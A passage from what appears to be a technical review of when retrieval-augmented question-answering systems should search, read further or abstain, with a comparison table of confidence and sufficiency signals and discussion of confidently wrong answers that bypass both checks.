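| Whether to read one passage or five | Closed-book confidence (Dong and colleagues) | None reliable | Two or three passages for every question | Same |
| Whether to answer after reading | Sufficiency and confidence (Joren and colleagues) | Up to 10% | Confidence alone | A second model and, for open models, many samples |
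| Whether to answer after reading | Three checks (Julka) | 22 points | Answering everything | Five samples, two further checks and 92% of answers withheld |
| Whether to read complete documents | Token entropy (Olufadewa and colleagues) | About 15 points | Plain retrieval | Long-document calls for 18% of questions |

The best-supported use of closed-book confidence is to skip searches that would do more harm than good. This helps when the search engine is weak compared with what the model already knows, and when the system would skip most searches anyway. If retrieval is good and passages take little compute to process, reading two or three for every question is simpler and at least as accurate.

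Once the model has the text, the system needs a signal that depends on the text. Joren and colleagues provide the best evidence for such a signal, because their baseline already included the model's confidence. The attention-head classifiers from Xie and colleagues also respond to the text, but they are used to decide when to stop reading rather than whether to answer.

Using both kinds of signal in sequence can still miss confident errors. When the model is confidently wrong, as with "AFC", and the gate therefore skips the search, a check that runs only after a search doesn't run either. Occasionally searching on confident questions would show how often this happens, though some of those searches would be unnecessary.
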